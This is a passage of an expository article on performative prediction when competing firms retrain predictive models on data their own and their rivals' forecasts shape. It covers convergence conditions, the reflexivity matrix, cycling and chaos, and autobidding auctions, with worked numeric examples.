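# Feedback between competing firms' predictive models in a shared market

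## How deployed predictions change what they predict, and what several firms add

Firms use predictive models to decide what to charge, whom to lend to and where to send staff. Those decisions change how customers behave, and therefore the data the firm uses to train its next model. Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. When several firms in a market use models this way, each also trains on data shaped by its rivals' models. The forecasts may then settle at steady values, swing back and forth, or move further and further from where they began.

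### One firm and its own data

A ride-hailing company might forecast every Thursday how many people in one city district will want a ride on Friday evening, and use the forecast to set fares. When the forecast is high, the company raises fares, some people take the bus instead, and demand is lower than it would otherwise have been. The company then refits its model to Friday's figures and uses the new version the following week. Its records show only the total demand for Friday, not how much the weather, a concert or the fare affected it.

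A high forecast can also push demand up. If the company responds by sending more drivers, waits get shorter and more people book. Feedback is negative when higher forecasts lower the outcome and positive when they raise it; neither term means that the result is good or bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission, while a forecast that a patient will die can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment.

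The standard theory of supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, so it leaves all this out. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces that assumption, for a single firm, with a distribution map, a rule that gives the distribution of data that would appear after the firm deployed any given model. For a model with parameters θ, this distribution is written D(θ). In the ride-hailing company's case, D(θ) covers both the conditions that go into the forecast and the demand that follows.

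This basic framework assumes that the map from deployed models to data never changes. The same model must produce the same data whether it is deployed in March or October, so the framework excludes riders who remember last month's fares and districts where a new stadium opens. The stadium is an example of exogenous drift, which is change in the data that the deployed models did not cause. Real records mix exogenous drift with changes the models did cause, which is much of the reason feedback is hard to detect.

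Retraining means refitting the model to the data that appeared after the last deployment. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version in which the firm finds the exact best fit to the newest data and discards everything older. A model is performatively stable if the firm gets the same model back after deploying it, collecting the resulting data and refitting. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss (average error, by whatever measure the firm uses) when each candidate model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

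Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the optimal model can differ, using a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X takes the value +1 or −1, the chance of heads is 0.5 + μX + εθX, and the model forecasts 0.5 + θX. Here μ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast's effect, and ε is the strength of that effect. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

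Suppose that μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its forecast is exaggerated, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this way of improving accuracy "steering", as opposed to "learning".

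A firm can test whether its model is stable by refitting it on the data it already has and checking whether a better model turns up. To test whether the model is optimal, the firm would need to know what data would have appeared under models it never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point give the firm no reason to change its model, even if a different model would have done better in the market that its own deployment would have created.

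A stable point may not exist. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Any firm that acts on a cutoff creates this sort of jump. A ride-hailing company would do so if it switched on a surge fare once the forecast passed some level. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which students receive extra help.

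### Two firms and one outcome

With several firms, the distribution map depends on all of their models. A performatively stable point becomes a set of deployed models, each of which is the best fit to the data they jointly produce. The counterpart of optimality is a Nash equilibrium, a set of models in which no firm can gain by changing only its own model, taking into account how that change would affect the data.

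Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) distinguish precisely between a stable point and a Nash equilibrium in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*. When a firm adjusts its model slightly, its loss changes both because the new model fits the existing data better or worse and because the data themselves change. A firm that simply retrains accounts only for the first effect, which is zero for every firm at a stable point. At a Nash equilibrium, the sum of the two effects is zero for every firm.

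A very small market is enough to show what a second firm adds. Let z be Friday's demand in the whole district, in hundreds of requests above or below an ordinary Friday, so that negative values make sense. Two companies forecast it, and their forecasts are w1 and w2. Demand responds to both:

z = 10 + c(w1 + w2)

The number c is the effect of one firm's forecast on z, through the fares the firm sets or the drivers it sends. Each firm's model is a single number. Under squared error, the number that best fits last Friday's data is last Friday's z, so each firm uses that value as its next forecast.

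Suppose a single firm faces negative feedback, with c = −0.6. It forecasts 0, keeps fares low, and sees demand of 10. It then forecasts 10, raises fares, and sees demand of 10 − 6 = 4. Next it forecasts 4 and sees 7.6. The swings shrink, and the forecasts approach 6.25, the only forecast that matches demand after the firm acts on it.

Suppose a second firm just like the first enters the market. Both firms forecast demand of 0 and see 10. They then forecast 10 and raise fares, and each firm's increase lowers demand by 6, taking it from 10 to −2. Next they forecast −2 and cut fares, and demand rises to 12.4. Each swing is a fifth larger than the one before.

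The feedback multiplier, s, separates these cases. It measures how far the outcome moves when all firms' forecasts rise together by one unit, and here it equals c times the number of firms. The stable point lies at 10/(1 − s), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by s. That distance shrinks if s lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range it grows, with alternating overshoots when s is negative and in one direction when s is positive.

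| Firms | c | s | Successive forecasts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0, 10, 4, 7.6, 5.44 | Shrinking swings, settles at 6.25 |
| Two | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88 | Growing swings |
| One | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0, 10, 16, 19.6, 21.76 | Steady climb, settles at 25 |
| Two | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68 | Runs away upwards |

Firms that are each stable alone can therefore be unstable together. Each firm in the second row would settle if it had the market to itself, or if its rival were present but kept its forecast fixed, because the multiplier on its own loop would be −0.6 in both cases. An engineer who tested one firm's retraining under either condition would find it stable.

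The second row also has a stable point, at about 4.55. If both firms forecast exactly that, both would be right and neither would have a reason to change. Such self-consistent forecasts have long been known to exist. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself, because people act on it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast will still come true after publication, provided that the outcome stays within bounds and responds to the forecast without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument as a forerunner of the modern theory. But a forecaster can solve for the stable point only by knowing how the outcome responds to the forecast. Firms that retrain have only last week's data, and in this market retraining on those data moves their forecasts away from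 the stable point.

The toy model's lesson depends heavily on the assumption that the second firm brings its own influence. If the newcomer merely took half of the first firm's riders, each firm's c might fall to −0.3 and s would stay at −0.6. The outcome depends on the combined influence. Piliouras and Yu (2022) build the same additive structure into a richer model in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. Their motivating example is a market where hedge funds forecast a price and trade on their forecasts, with each fund's influence representing its capital. They ask whether enough entrants could destabilize such a market.

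A far more detailed simulation gives roughly the same arithmetic. In *REFLEX*, Nagarajan and Ashok (2026) model corporate-bond dealers who retrain their quoting rules on the trades that their own quotes attract. They measured how strongly a joint change in quotes carries over into the next round of retraining, which corresponds to the size of s. The figure was 0.786 with one dealer, 1.369 with two and 2.480 with three. Multiplying the one-dealer figure by the number of dealers would give 1.571 for two and 2.357 for three. A dealer who was stable alone therefore became part of an unstable pair. These figures come from a single simulated run in which all the trade that one dealer drives off goes to the others. Nagarajan and Ashok's formula gives less amplification when less trade spills over, and none when no trade does. In the three-dealer market, quotes oscillated against a cap instead of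 growing indefinitely. Most real markets have limits of that kind, so "diverges" in the linear example is best read as "moves until it reaches a limit".

### Who reacts to whom

The example assumes that both firms observe the same number, which is more realistic in some markets than in others. Narang and colleagues illustrate a shared population with mapping apps that forecast travel times on the same roads. Drivers follow the recommended routes, and every app then observes the congestion that all of them helped to cause.

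Each ride-hailing company sees its own bookings, which depend on its rival's fares as well as its own because riders compare prices. Narang and colleagues modeled such a market with Uber and Lyft data from eleven locations in Boston. In their model, a company's demand falls when it raises its price and rises when its competitor raises prices. They took the base demand from real rides but set the strength of the response using a rule of thumb (a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%), so the model illustrates how demand depends on both companies' prices but does not measure that dependence.

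Separate populations can go wrong in a way that a shared one cannot. Suppose that a firm's demand falls by 0.6 for each unit of its own forecast and rises by 0.6 for each unit of its rival's:

z1 = 10 − 0.6w1 + 0.6w2  
z2 = 10 − 0.6w2 + 0.6w1

If both forecasts rise together, nothing happens, so s is zero and the market looks as safe as it could be. But if the firms start with forecasts of 10 and 11, their next forecasts are 10.6 and 9.4, then 9.28 and 10.72. The firm with the higher forecast charges more and loses riders to the other, which then raises its own forecast and price. The gap between them grows by a fifth each round. A single multiplier is enough when every firm predicts the same outcome, but when their populations differ, the pattern of influence between firms matters as well as its total strength. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) accounts for this with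 a table, called the reflexivity matrix, that records how strongly each firm can move each other firm's retrained model.

Li, Yau and Wai (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, study a setting in which training together helps learners' models settle. Each learner serves a separate population that reacts only to its own provider, but the learners want to agree on one common model. Their example is a spam filter that runs on several regional mail servers. Suppose one region responds to the forecast with a strength of −1.2 and another with −0.2. If the first region's server trained alone, its forecast would swing ever more widely. If the two servers fit a single forecast to their pooled data, the response is the average, −0.7, and the forecast settles. Li and colleagues prove more generally that convergence depends on the average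 sensitivity, so less sensitive populations stabilize the others.

Competitors seldom try to agree on a model, and the first two arrangements describe most of the markets where they compete. The closest commercial equivalent of the third is probably a vendor that fits one model to the pooled data of many clients. Even there, the steadying effect depends on each client's customers being isolated from the other clients' customers. If the clients compete for the same customers, the common model acts on a shared population, and the clients' influences on it add up again.

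### What happens, and how a firm could know

Sociologists studied this loop long before machine learning researchers did. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) dates the sociological work back to Robert Merton in 1948. The term "performativity" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person who says "I apologize" is performing an apology rather than describing one. Sociologists of markets use the word for the effect that using a theory or model has on what it describes. Michel Callon argued in 1998 that economic theories help to constitute markets, and *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) calls the Black-Scholes option-pricing model the canonical demonstration. The sociologists' evidence comes from how traders responded to a model,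 a response that the equations of performative prediction take as given.

One question throughout this work is whether a particular market of retraining firms will settle, oscillate or diverge. In the linear example, the answer takes one line of algebra, but only because c is known, the response is a straight line, and both firms retrain at the same time and in the same way.

A firm in such a market cannot tell from its own log whether it is moving demand alone or together with a rival. In the two-firm market with s = −1.2, the first firm's log shows forecasts of 0, 10, −2 and 12.4, followed by demand of 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.88. These points fit a straight line perfectly, with demand equal to 10 minus 1.2 times the firm's own forecast. The firm would conclude that it moves demand by 1.2 for each unit it forecasts, when its true effect is half that. Because its rival's forecasts moved in step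 with its own, the log is identical to one from a market with a single, more influential firm. If the firm deliberately changed its forecast while its rival kept to the usual routine, it would see demand move that week by 0.6 for each unit of the change. It would then know its own effect, but not the combined effect of −1.2 that keeps the market from settling.

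## When joint retraining is proved to settle

In the two-firm market of the last section, whether forecasts settled depended on a single number, because demand responded linearly, with a known slope. Real firms do not know the shape of the response, and their models have many parameters instead of one. Narang and colleagues proved that joint retraining still settles if the market's reactions are weak enough, a condition that requires only upper limits on those reactions.

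Their game has n firms. Firm i chooses a model w_i, and its data z_i follow a distribution D_i(w) that depends on the whole list of deployed models, w = (w1, ..., wn). The firm wants a low expected loss:

L_i(w) = E[ℓ_i(w_i, z_i)], where z_i follows D_i(w)

Rivals' models affect this loss only through the data. Narang and colleagues also allow losses that depend directly on rivals' models, but regard the simpler version as the usual one in practice. All firms retrain at the same time.

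### What retraining leaves out

Stable points differ from Nash equilibria because a firm that retrains ignores how its own model changes the data. In Narang and colleagues' notation, P_i is the slope of firm i's expected loss with the data held fixed, and Q_i is the slope due to the data's response to firm i's model. Retraining brings P_i to zero, but a Nash equilibrium requires P_i + Q_i to be zero.

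A small pricing market shows how much Q_i can matter. Suppose two ride-hailing companies charge p1 and p2, and demand for each is

z1 = 10 − 0.6p1 + 0.3p2  
z2 = 10 − 0.6p2 + 0.3p1

Each company wants to maximize pz − p²/2, where p is its price and z is demand. This is its revenue minus a penalty on high prices. Without the penalty, a company that took demand as fixed would raise its price without limit. With the penalty, the best price for a fixed demand z is p = z, so each company retrains by setting its price equal to last week's demand.

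In this market, P is p − z, and Q is 0.6p, the revenue a company loses from riders who leave when it raises its price by one unit. Retraining leads both companies to charge 7.69. Q is then 4.6, so either company could gain by charging less. If one cut its price to 5.59 while the other stayed at 7.69, its return would rise from 29.6 to 34.4. It would never find this cut by retraining on its own data, because 7.69 is the best price for last week's demand. At the Nash equilibrium, both companies charge 5.26.

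Narang and colleagues leave open which of the two outcomes is more efficient in general. In the small pricing market, the Nash equilibrium is better for the companies. Their combined return would be highest at a price of 6.25, and they get 97.5% of that return at the Nash equilibrium and 94.7% at the stable point. The ranking reverses if every rider one company drives away goes to the other, with responses of −0.4 to its own price and +0.4 to its rival's. The stable price is then 10, exactly what a single owner of both companies would charge, while the Nash price is 7.14. Companies that overlook their own effect on demand see no reason to undercut each other, so they earn more and riders pay more than at the Nash equilibrium.

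### A condition on the strength of the reactions

The convergence theorem rests on three assumptions. First, each firm's expected loss on fixed data is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward around its minimum with a curvature of at least α. Second, each firm's loss is smooth, in the sense that the slope of firm i's loss changes by at most β_i when a data point moves by one unit. Third, the data shift at most in proportion to changes in the models, so a change of size one in the joint list w moves firm i's distribution by at most γ_i. Narang and colleagues measure that movement with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into another.

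These assumptions exclude some common practices. A surge fare that switches on at a cutoff violates the third, because a tiny change in the model can shift demand by a fixed amount. The theorem does not directly cover neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters.

When the assumptions hold, the firms settle if

ρ = √( Σ (β_i γ_i / α)² ) < 1

The proof compares two histories of the same market. In one the firms deploy w and retrain to y. In the other they deploy w′ and retrain to y′. Let G_w(y) be the list of all firms' slopes at the models y, on the data that w produced. Since y is the best fit to those data, G_w(y) is zero, and G_w′(y′) is zero for the same reason. (If the models have to stay within limits, inequalities replace the zeros and the argument still works.) Strong convexity means that slopes change at least at the rate α between two sets of models:

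α‖y − y′‖² ≤ (G_w(y) − G_w(y′)) · (y − y′)

Both G_w(y) and G_w′(y′) are zero, so one can replace the other. The right-hand side then compares slopes at the same models, y′, on two different sets of data. Firm i's data differ between the histories by at most γ_i‖w − w′‖, so its slope differs by at most β_iγ_i‖w − w′‖. Combining the firms and cancelling one factor of ‖y − y′‖ gives

α‖y − y′‖ ≤ √( Σ β_i²γ_i² ) ‖w − w′‖

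Dividing by α gives ‖y − y′‖ ≤ ρ‖w − w′‖. In other words, new data tilt each firm's loss curve by a limited amount, and the more sharply the curve bends, the less the tilt moves its lowest point. If ρ is below one, every round brings the two histories closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable point, which retraining approaches from any start. The deployed models themselves converge, which is a stronger result than stability of their average over time.

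In the pricing market with responses of −0.6 and +0.3, α and β are both 1 and γ is √(0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.67, for each company. ρ is therefore 0.95, so the companies settle. They do so slightly faster than ρ implies, because each round multiplies the gap between their prices by −0.9 and the distance of their average from the stable price by −0.3. In the earlier market where two firms each move one shared demand figure by −0.6, ρ is 1.2, the same size as the feedback multiplier s, and retraining diverges. If each firm moved demand by +0.5 instead, ρ would be exactly 1 and no stable point would exist. Forecasts starting from zero would rise by 10 every week.

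Narang and colleagues also use these constants to bound the distance between a Nash equilibrium and the stable point, but the bound can be very loose. In the pricing market, the bound is about 97, while the actual distance, measured across both companies' prices, is 3.4. The formula for the bound divides by α − √(Σ β_i²γ_i²), which approaches zero as ρ approaches one.

The test is stricter than necessary because it uses a single α, set by the firm with the flattest loss curve. Suppose two firms each have βγ = 0.9, but their losses have curvatures of 1 and 3. With α = 1 for both, ρ is 1.27 and the market fails the test. Narang and colleagues show that when rivals affect a firm's loss only through its data, each firm can use its own curvature. ρ then falls to 0.95, and the market passes.

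Exact refitting is demanding, and many firms instead adjust the old model slightly in the direction that reduces its loss on new data. For these gradient updates, Narang and colleagues first prove convergence only for ρ below 1/(2 + √2), about 0.29. They add that a longer argument extends the result to every ρ below one, so the tighter limit comes from the simpler proof and is not evidence that small steps are dangerous.

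Updates based on a single random observation also converge for ρ below one, provided that the steps shrink on a suitable schedule. As ρ approaches one, the guarantee requires more observations, up to 1/(1 − ρ)² times as many as in a market that does not react. At ρ = 0.9, that is up to 100 times as many.

### Who influences whom

Narang and colleagues' test measures how strongly each firm's data react to the market as a whole but does not account for which rival caused the reaction. Consider a ring of four firms in which each firm's retrained model moves by 0.6 for every unit that one neighbor's model moves, and nothing else affects it. If firm A's model shifts by 1, then over the next three rounds firm B's shifts by 0.6, firm C's by 0.36 and firm D's by 0.22. By the time the shift returns to A, it has shrunk to 0.13. The ring therefore settles, but with α and β equal to 1 the test gives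 ρ = 0.6 × √4 = 1.2.

The test gives too high a value because it counts the whole market's change, ‖w − w′‖, in full for every firm. That would be right for firm B if A had made all of the change, and for firm C if B had made all of it, but A and B cannot both have made all of it.

The reflexivity matrix of Mahrous and Di Pietro, written Γ, keeps the pairs separate. Its entry in row i and column j is

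Γ_ij = a_ij / μ_i

Here a_ij is the most that the slope of firm i's loss can change when firm j's model moves by one unit, and μ_i is the curvature of firm i's loss. The ratio a_ij/μ_i limits how far firm j can move firm i's retrained model. The diagonal entries bound each firm's effect on itself.

The convergence proof starts by applying the same bending-curve argument to one pair of firms at a time. Let d_t be the list of gaps between two histories after t rounds, with one gap for each firm. Then d_(t+1) ≤ Γd_t in every entry, so d_t ≤ Γ^t d_0. If the spectral radius of Γ is below one, Γ^t shrinks to zero, and so do the gaps. The ring meets this condition, with a spectral radius of 0.6.

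Mahrous and Di Pietro show that for one-parameter models with squared-error loss and non-negative linear responses, the spectral radius never exceeds ρ. The difference between the two widens with the number of firms. In a ring of k firms, the older test rejects any influence of 1/√k or more, which is 0.1 for 100 firms, while the new test accepts any influence below 1.

Errors can grow at first even when the spectral radius is below one. Suppose a one-unit change in a large firm's model shifts a small rival's model by 2 units in the next round, and a one-unit change in the small firm's model shifts the large firm's by 0.3. The spectral radius is √(2 × 0.3), or 0.77. If only the large firm's model starts off its stable value, by one unit, the small firm's model is off by 2 a round later, and the large firm's is off by 0.6 the round after that. An engineer watching only the small firm would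 see its error rise from 0 to 2, even though the market is guaranteed to settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro account for this initial growth by weighting each firm's error separately when they measure distance. Dividing the small firm's error by 2.58 changes the sequence 1, 2, 0.6 to 1, 0.77, 0.6, which shrinks by the same factor each round.

Settling can also take a long time. In a linear market where each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by the spectral radius, reducing that distance to a thousandth of its initial value takes 10 rounds at a radius of 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99. Firms that retrain weekly would need 13 years for 688 rounds, and few markets stay unchanged that long. If each round of retraining also misses the exact best fit by up to η, Mahrous and Di Pietro's bound guarantees only that the firms end up within η/(1 − r) of the stable point, where r is the factor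 by which the weighted distance shrinks each round. At r = 0.9, that is 10η.

### What a failed test means

The entries of Γ are upper limits on the size of each effect and carry no signs, so the matrix cannot represent two effects that cancel. Suppose one firm sends more drivers when its forecast rises, which raises demand by 0.8 per unit, and another raises its fares, which lowers demand by 0.8:

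z = 10 + 0.8w1 − 0.8w2

Both firms forecast demand z. Every entry of Γ is 0.8 and its spectral radius is 1.6, well above the limit. But if both forecasts rise together, demand does not change, so the true multiplier is zero. If the firms start with forecasts of 10 and 11, demand is 9.2, and both adopt 9.2 as their next forecast. Demand is then 10, both firms forecast 10, and the market stays there. Mahrous and Di Pietro say that failing the test does not show that a market is unstable.

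The effects cancel only because the firms retrain at the same moment. If they instead take turns, each refitting to the demand that followed the other's latest deployment, the second firm's successive forecasts from the same start are 11, 8.56, 11.56, 8.08 and 12.23, and the swings keep growing. A spectral radius below one would have ruled this out, because the weighted distance would then shrink over each full round, whichever firm went first. Ignoring signs therefore makes the test stricter than necessary for firms that retrain together, but its guarantee still holds if the schedule changes.

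| Market | ρ | Spectral radius of Γ | Simultaneous retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies setting prices, −0.6 own and +0.3 rival | 0.95 | 0.9 | Settles |
| Ring of four, 0.6 each | 1.2 | 0.6 | Settles |
| One shared outcome, −0.6 and −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Growing swings |
| Separate demands, −0.6 own and +0.6 rival | 1.2 | 1.2 | Growing gap between firms |
| One shared outcome, +0.8 and −0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Settles |

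The last two markets both have a feedback multiplier of zero, but only the one with a shared outcome settles. The multiplier therefore can't be used to detect that the market with separate demands fails to settle. The matrix wrongly suggests that the shared-outcome market might not settle.

Some markets with a spectral radius above one diverge under retraining, so no general guarantee for retraining can extend past that point. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove a stronger negative result for every learning rule that works from the firms' own histories. They construct a market with spectral radius 1 + ε, in which an outside influence of size Δ pushes either up or down and the firms do not know which. The stable points for the two directions lie 2Δ/ε apart. Random noise with variance 8Δ²/ε hides the direction, so the firms need on the order of 1/ε rounds to infer it reliably. In every round in which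 their models are closer to the wrong stable point, their combined excess loss is at least Δ²/2. Expected losses therefore grow in proportion to time. Pooling the firms' observations would not help, because the proof holds even for a learner who sees all of them.

This result is narrower than "phase transition" in the paper's title suggests. It concerns one constructed family of markets, with all the amplification in a single direction and noise that grows as ε shrinks. It also covers only horizons of up to c/ε rounds, where the proof sets c to one half. At ε = 0.01, the guarantee of loss lasts 50 rounds. At ε = 0.2, which matches the spectral radius of 1.2 in the two-firm market, it lasts two. Without noise, each firm in that market could draw a line through two weeks of forecasts and demand to find where the two are equal, and the firms could escape quickly by moving there together. Mahrous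 and Di Pietro leave open which markets above the threshold are learnable.

*Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (Wang, Yau and Wai, 2023) studies learners linked by two networks, one describing which learners cooperate and the other describing whose models affect whose data. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, the paper derives a spectral condition that is both necessary and sufficient when responses are linear and losses are squared errors. Failing the condition is therefore informative, but only if the assumed form of the response is correct. The paper also traces how a disturbance to the data changes each learner's equilibrium model, and relates the size of the change to the learner's centrality in the network.

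### Forcing the condition to hold

Firms can also meet the condition by changing their losses. If firm i adds a penalty of strength λ_i for moving away from some reference model, the curvature of its loss rises and its row of the reflexivity matrix becomes a_ij/(μ_i + λ_i). In the two-firm market with a spectral radius of 1.2, any λ above 0.2 is enough. But the penalty also moves the stable point. With λ = 0.5 and a reference of zero, both firms' forecasts stop oscillating and settle at 3.70, but demand is 5.56, so they are too low by 1.86 every week.

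Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, build an algorithm around such a penalty. Firms cannot check Narang and colleagues' condition, they argue, because measuring a Wasserstein distance takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the constants depend on an unknown response. They replace the product β_iγ_i with one quantity, ε̂_i, the largest change in the slope of firm i's loss per unit change in the joint models. Retraining converges if α exceeds √(Σ ε̂_i²). With finite samples, the threshold doubles and convergence is guaranteed only with high probability. After each round, the algorithm raises its estimate of ε̂_i if a larger change has occurred, and adds enough penalty to keep α at 2.1 times √(Σ ε̂_i²).

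In simulations, the method usually beat plain retraining by a wide margin. For two platforms whose forecasts shifted the outcomes they predicted, the combined error was 0.027, compared with 0.102 to 0.123 for retraining. In a ride-share market based on Uber and Lyft data from Boston, with an assumed S-shaped response to price, total revenue under the weakest feedback was $228,348 with the method and $207,515 with retraining. Under the strongest feedback, it was $214,854 with the method and $49,624 with retraining.

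Part of this success may come from the penalty keeping the models small. The forecasting error was identical to four decimal places at every strength of feedback, as one would expect if the models were too small to move the data much. In the ride-share simulation, Zhong and colleagues credit the extra revenue to prices about 5% lower than under the other methods. Retraining companies in the small pricing market charge too much because they overlook the riders they lose, and a penalty on high prices would correct some of that error whether or not it stabilized anything. The same penalty can make forecasts less accurate. In the two-firm market, a factor of 2.1 would hold both forecasts at 2.69 while demand was 6.77.

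"Arbitrary" in the paper's title means that the response can have an unknown shape, but a response that jumps at a cutoff can still make ε̂_i infinite. The largest change seen so far may also be smaller than the largest possible change, which would make the penalty too small for the guarantee to apply. Competitors face a harder obstacle because each firm's penalty depends on the ε̂ values of all the firms, and a firm can't estimate even its own value without knowing how far its rivals' models moved in the last round.

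## When joint retraining cycles, runs away or turns chaotic

The convergence proofs require a market to respond both smoothly and weakly to forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any one of their conditions fails. The surge fare mentioned earlier, which switches on at a cutoff, violates the requirement of a smooth response.

Suppose a busy Friday counts as 1 and a quiet one as 0, and the company charges a surge fare, which keeps riders at home, whenever its forecast exceeds one half. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and every forecast is as wrong as possible. No forecast is stable, because any forecast up to one half produces a busy Friday and any higher one produces a quiet Friday. The best forecast is exactly one half, which is off by one half every week, but retraining on the first busy Friday would change it to 1.

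A smaller jump makes the swings smaller but doesn't end them. If the surge fare cut demand only from 0.6 to 0.4, forecasts would alternate between those two values. Adding a second company that retrained on the same demand would not stop the swings either, because both companies would adopt the same forecast after one round and then alternate together.

### Chaos from too much influence

Markets that respond smoothly can also fail to settle, even when firms adjust their models gradually. In Piliouras and Yu's model, n firms forecast one shared outcome, such as a price, from several features, such as pieces of economic data. Each firm's model is a list of weights on the features, none of them negative, which add up to one. The outcome is

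y = (θ0 − λ1θ1 − ... − λnθn) · x + noise

Here x is the list of features, θ0 is the list of weights that would apply if the firms had no effect, θi is firm i's list of weights, and λi is firm i's influence. Each λi is positive and enters with a minus sign, so higher forecasts lower the outcome. The total influence, L, is the sum of the λi.

Each round, a firm updates its existing weights with the exponentiated gradient rule instead of refitting from scratch. It multiplies each weight by exp(−ηg), where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the firm's expected squared error with respect to that weight, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

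Piliouras and Yu prove that, for given influences, the models converge to the stable point if the learning rates are small enough. They also prove that if the firms keep a common learning rate, however small, the market becomes chaotic once L passes a limit they call a carrying capacity. Free entry can push a market past this limit, because every entrant that brings its own influence raises L. In slides on the paper, they apply the result to credit scoring, where influence grows with the number of banks, and to traffic forecasts, where it grows with the number of drivers who follow the forecast.

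Their simulation has two features and identical firms, so a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole market. Each round changes it to

p / (p + (1 − p) exp(u(p − 0.7))), with u = 20η(1 + L)

The stable point is p = 0.7, and u measures how steeply the firms react to deviations from it. Near 0.7, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.21u, where 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, so the market settles if u is below about 9.5. With a learning rate η of 0.05, u equals 1 + L, and the market loses stability near L = 8.5. If each firm has an influence of 1, the market settles with eight firms but not with nine. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 would raise the limit to 46 firms.

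Just past the limit, with nine firms, p ends up only alternating between about 0.57 and 0.83. In Piliouras and Yu's chaotic run, L = 14 and p moves from 0.2 to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34. A market that started at 0.21 would stay close to this path for several rounds, but after nineteen rounds one market would be at about 0.3 and the other at about 0.5. The irregular movement persists when the firms estimate the slope from noisy samples.

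The theorem concerns Li-Yorke chaos. A system is chaotic in this sense if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly separate by at least some fixed distance. Piliouras and Yu prove this for two features and a common learning rate, using firms that start from identical models. They find a path that implies a cycle of three rounds, and a theorem by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke then implies chaos and cycles of every other length.

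A market can meet the formal definition of chaos without looking disordered, because the set of starting points in the definition can be so small that a randomly chosen start almost never falls in it. The run at L = 14, on the other hand, looks chaotic even though the market has no three-round cycle there. After the first few rounds, p always alternates between values above and below 0.7, so any cycle must have an even length. The evidence of chaos at L = 14 therefore comes from the simulation, and the theorem's argument applies only at some higher L. An observer of the L = 14 market could predict the direction of each overshoot but would struggle to predict its size for long.

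### Chaos among automated bidders

Advertisers increasingly use software called autobidders to bid in online auctions. The advertiser sets a target, for example that the ads it wins must be worth at least what it pays for them. The autobidder bids each ad slot's value to the advertiser times a multiplier m, which is the same for all slots. Under the example target, it raises m when the ads won are worth more than the advertiser paid and lowers m when they are worth less. Each autobidder adjusts its multiplier to results that all the bidders jointly produced, so the feedback loop is similar to that between predictive models, although a multiplier is not a forecast.

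*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that two bidders and two slots are enough for chaos. Each bidder values its preferred slot at 2 and the other at 1. Each slot goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. If both bid their values times the same multiplier m, each wins its preferred slot and pays m, so its value exceeds its payment by 2 − m. The paper studies an update that changes m to m × exp(η(2 − m)).

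The multiplier m is in balance at 2, and if it starts nearby, it settles there when the rate η is below 1. At η = 1.1 it alternates between about 1 and 3. At η = 1.5 it moves irregularly, and Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues prove Li-Yorke chaos for η above about 1.61. If the autobidders never let m fall below 1, the chaos disappears and they settle into a two-round cycle. That rule would be sensible because bidding less than a slot is worth never helps them.

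In this example, chaos leaves welfare (the total value the bidders receive) and the auctioneer's average revenue both at 4, the same as when the multipliers settle. Welfare stays at 4 because each bidder still wins the slot it prefers. Revenue is 2m in each round, and m averages 2 over time. Each round multiplies m by exp(η(2 − m)), so any other average would drive m to zero or infinity.

In another of their examples, chaos lowers welfare and revenue. A single autobidder faces many items with different reserve prices, the minimum prices at which the auctioneer will sell, and adjusts m by simple gradient steps. Welfare and revenue are both 2 at the equilibrium and average close to 2 when m cycles. When m is chaotic, they average far less. At a learning rate of 3, both average about 1.33 for almost every starting bid, because the bidder repeatedly overbids and then cuts its bids so sharply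 that it wins very little for a while. Irregular bids alone therefore don't show that a market is performing badly.

### Moving only part of the way

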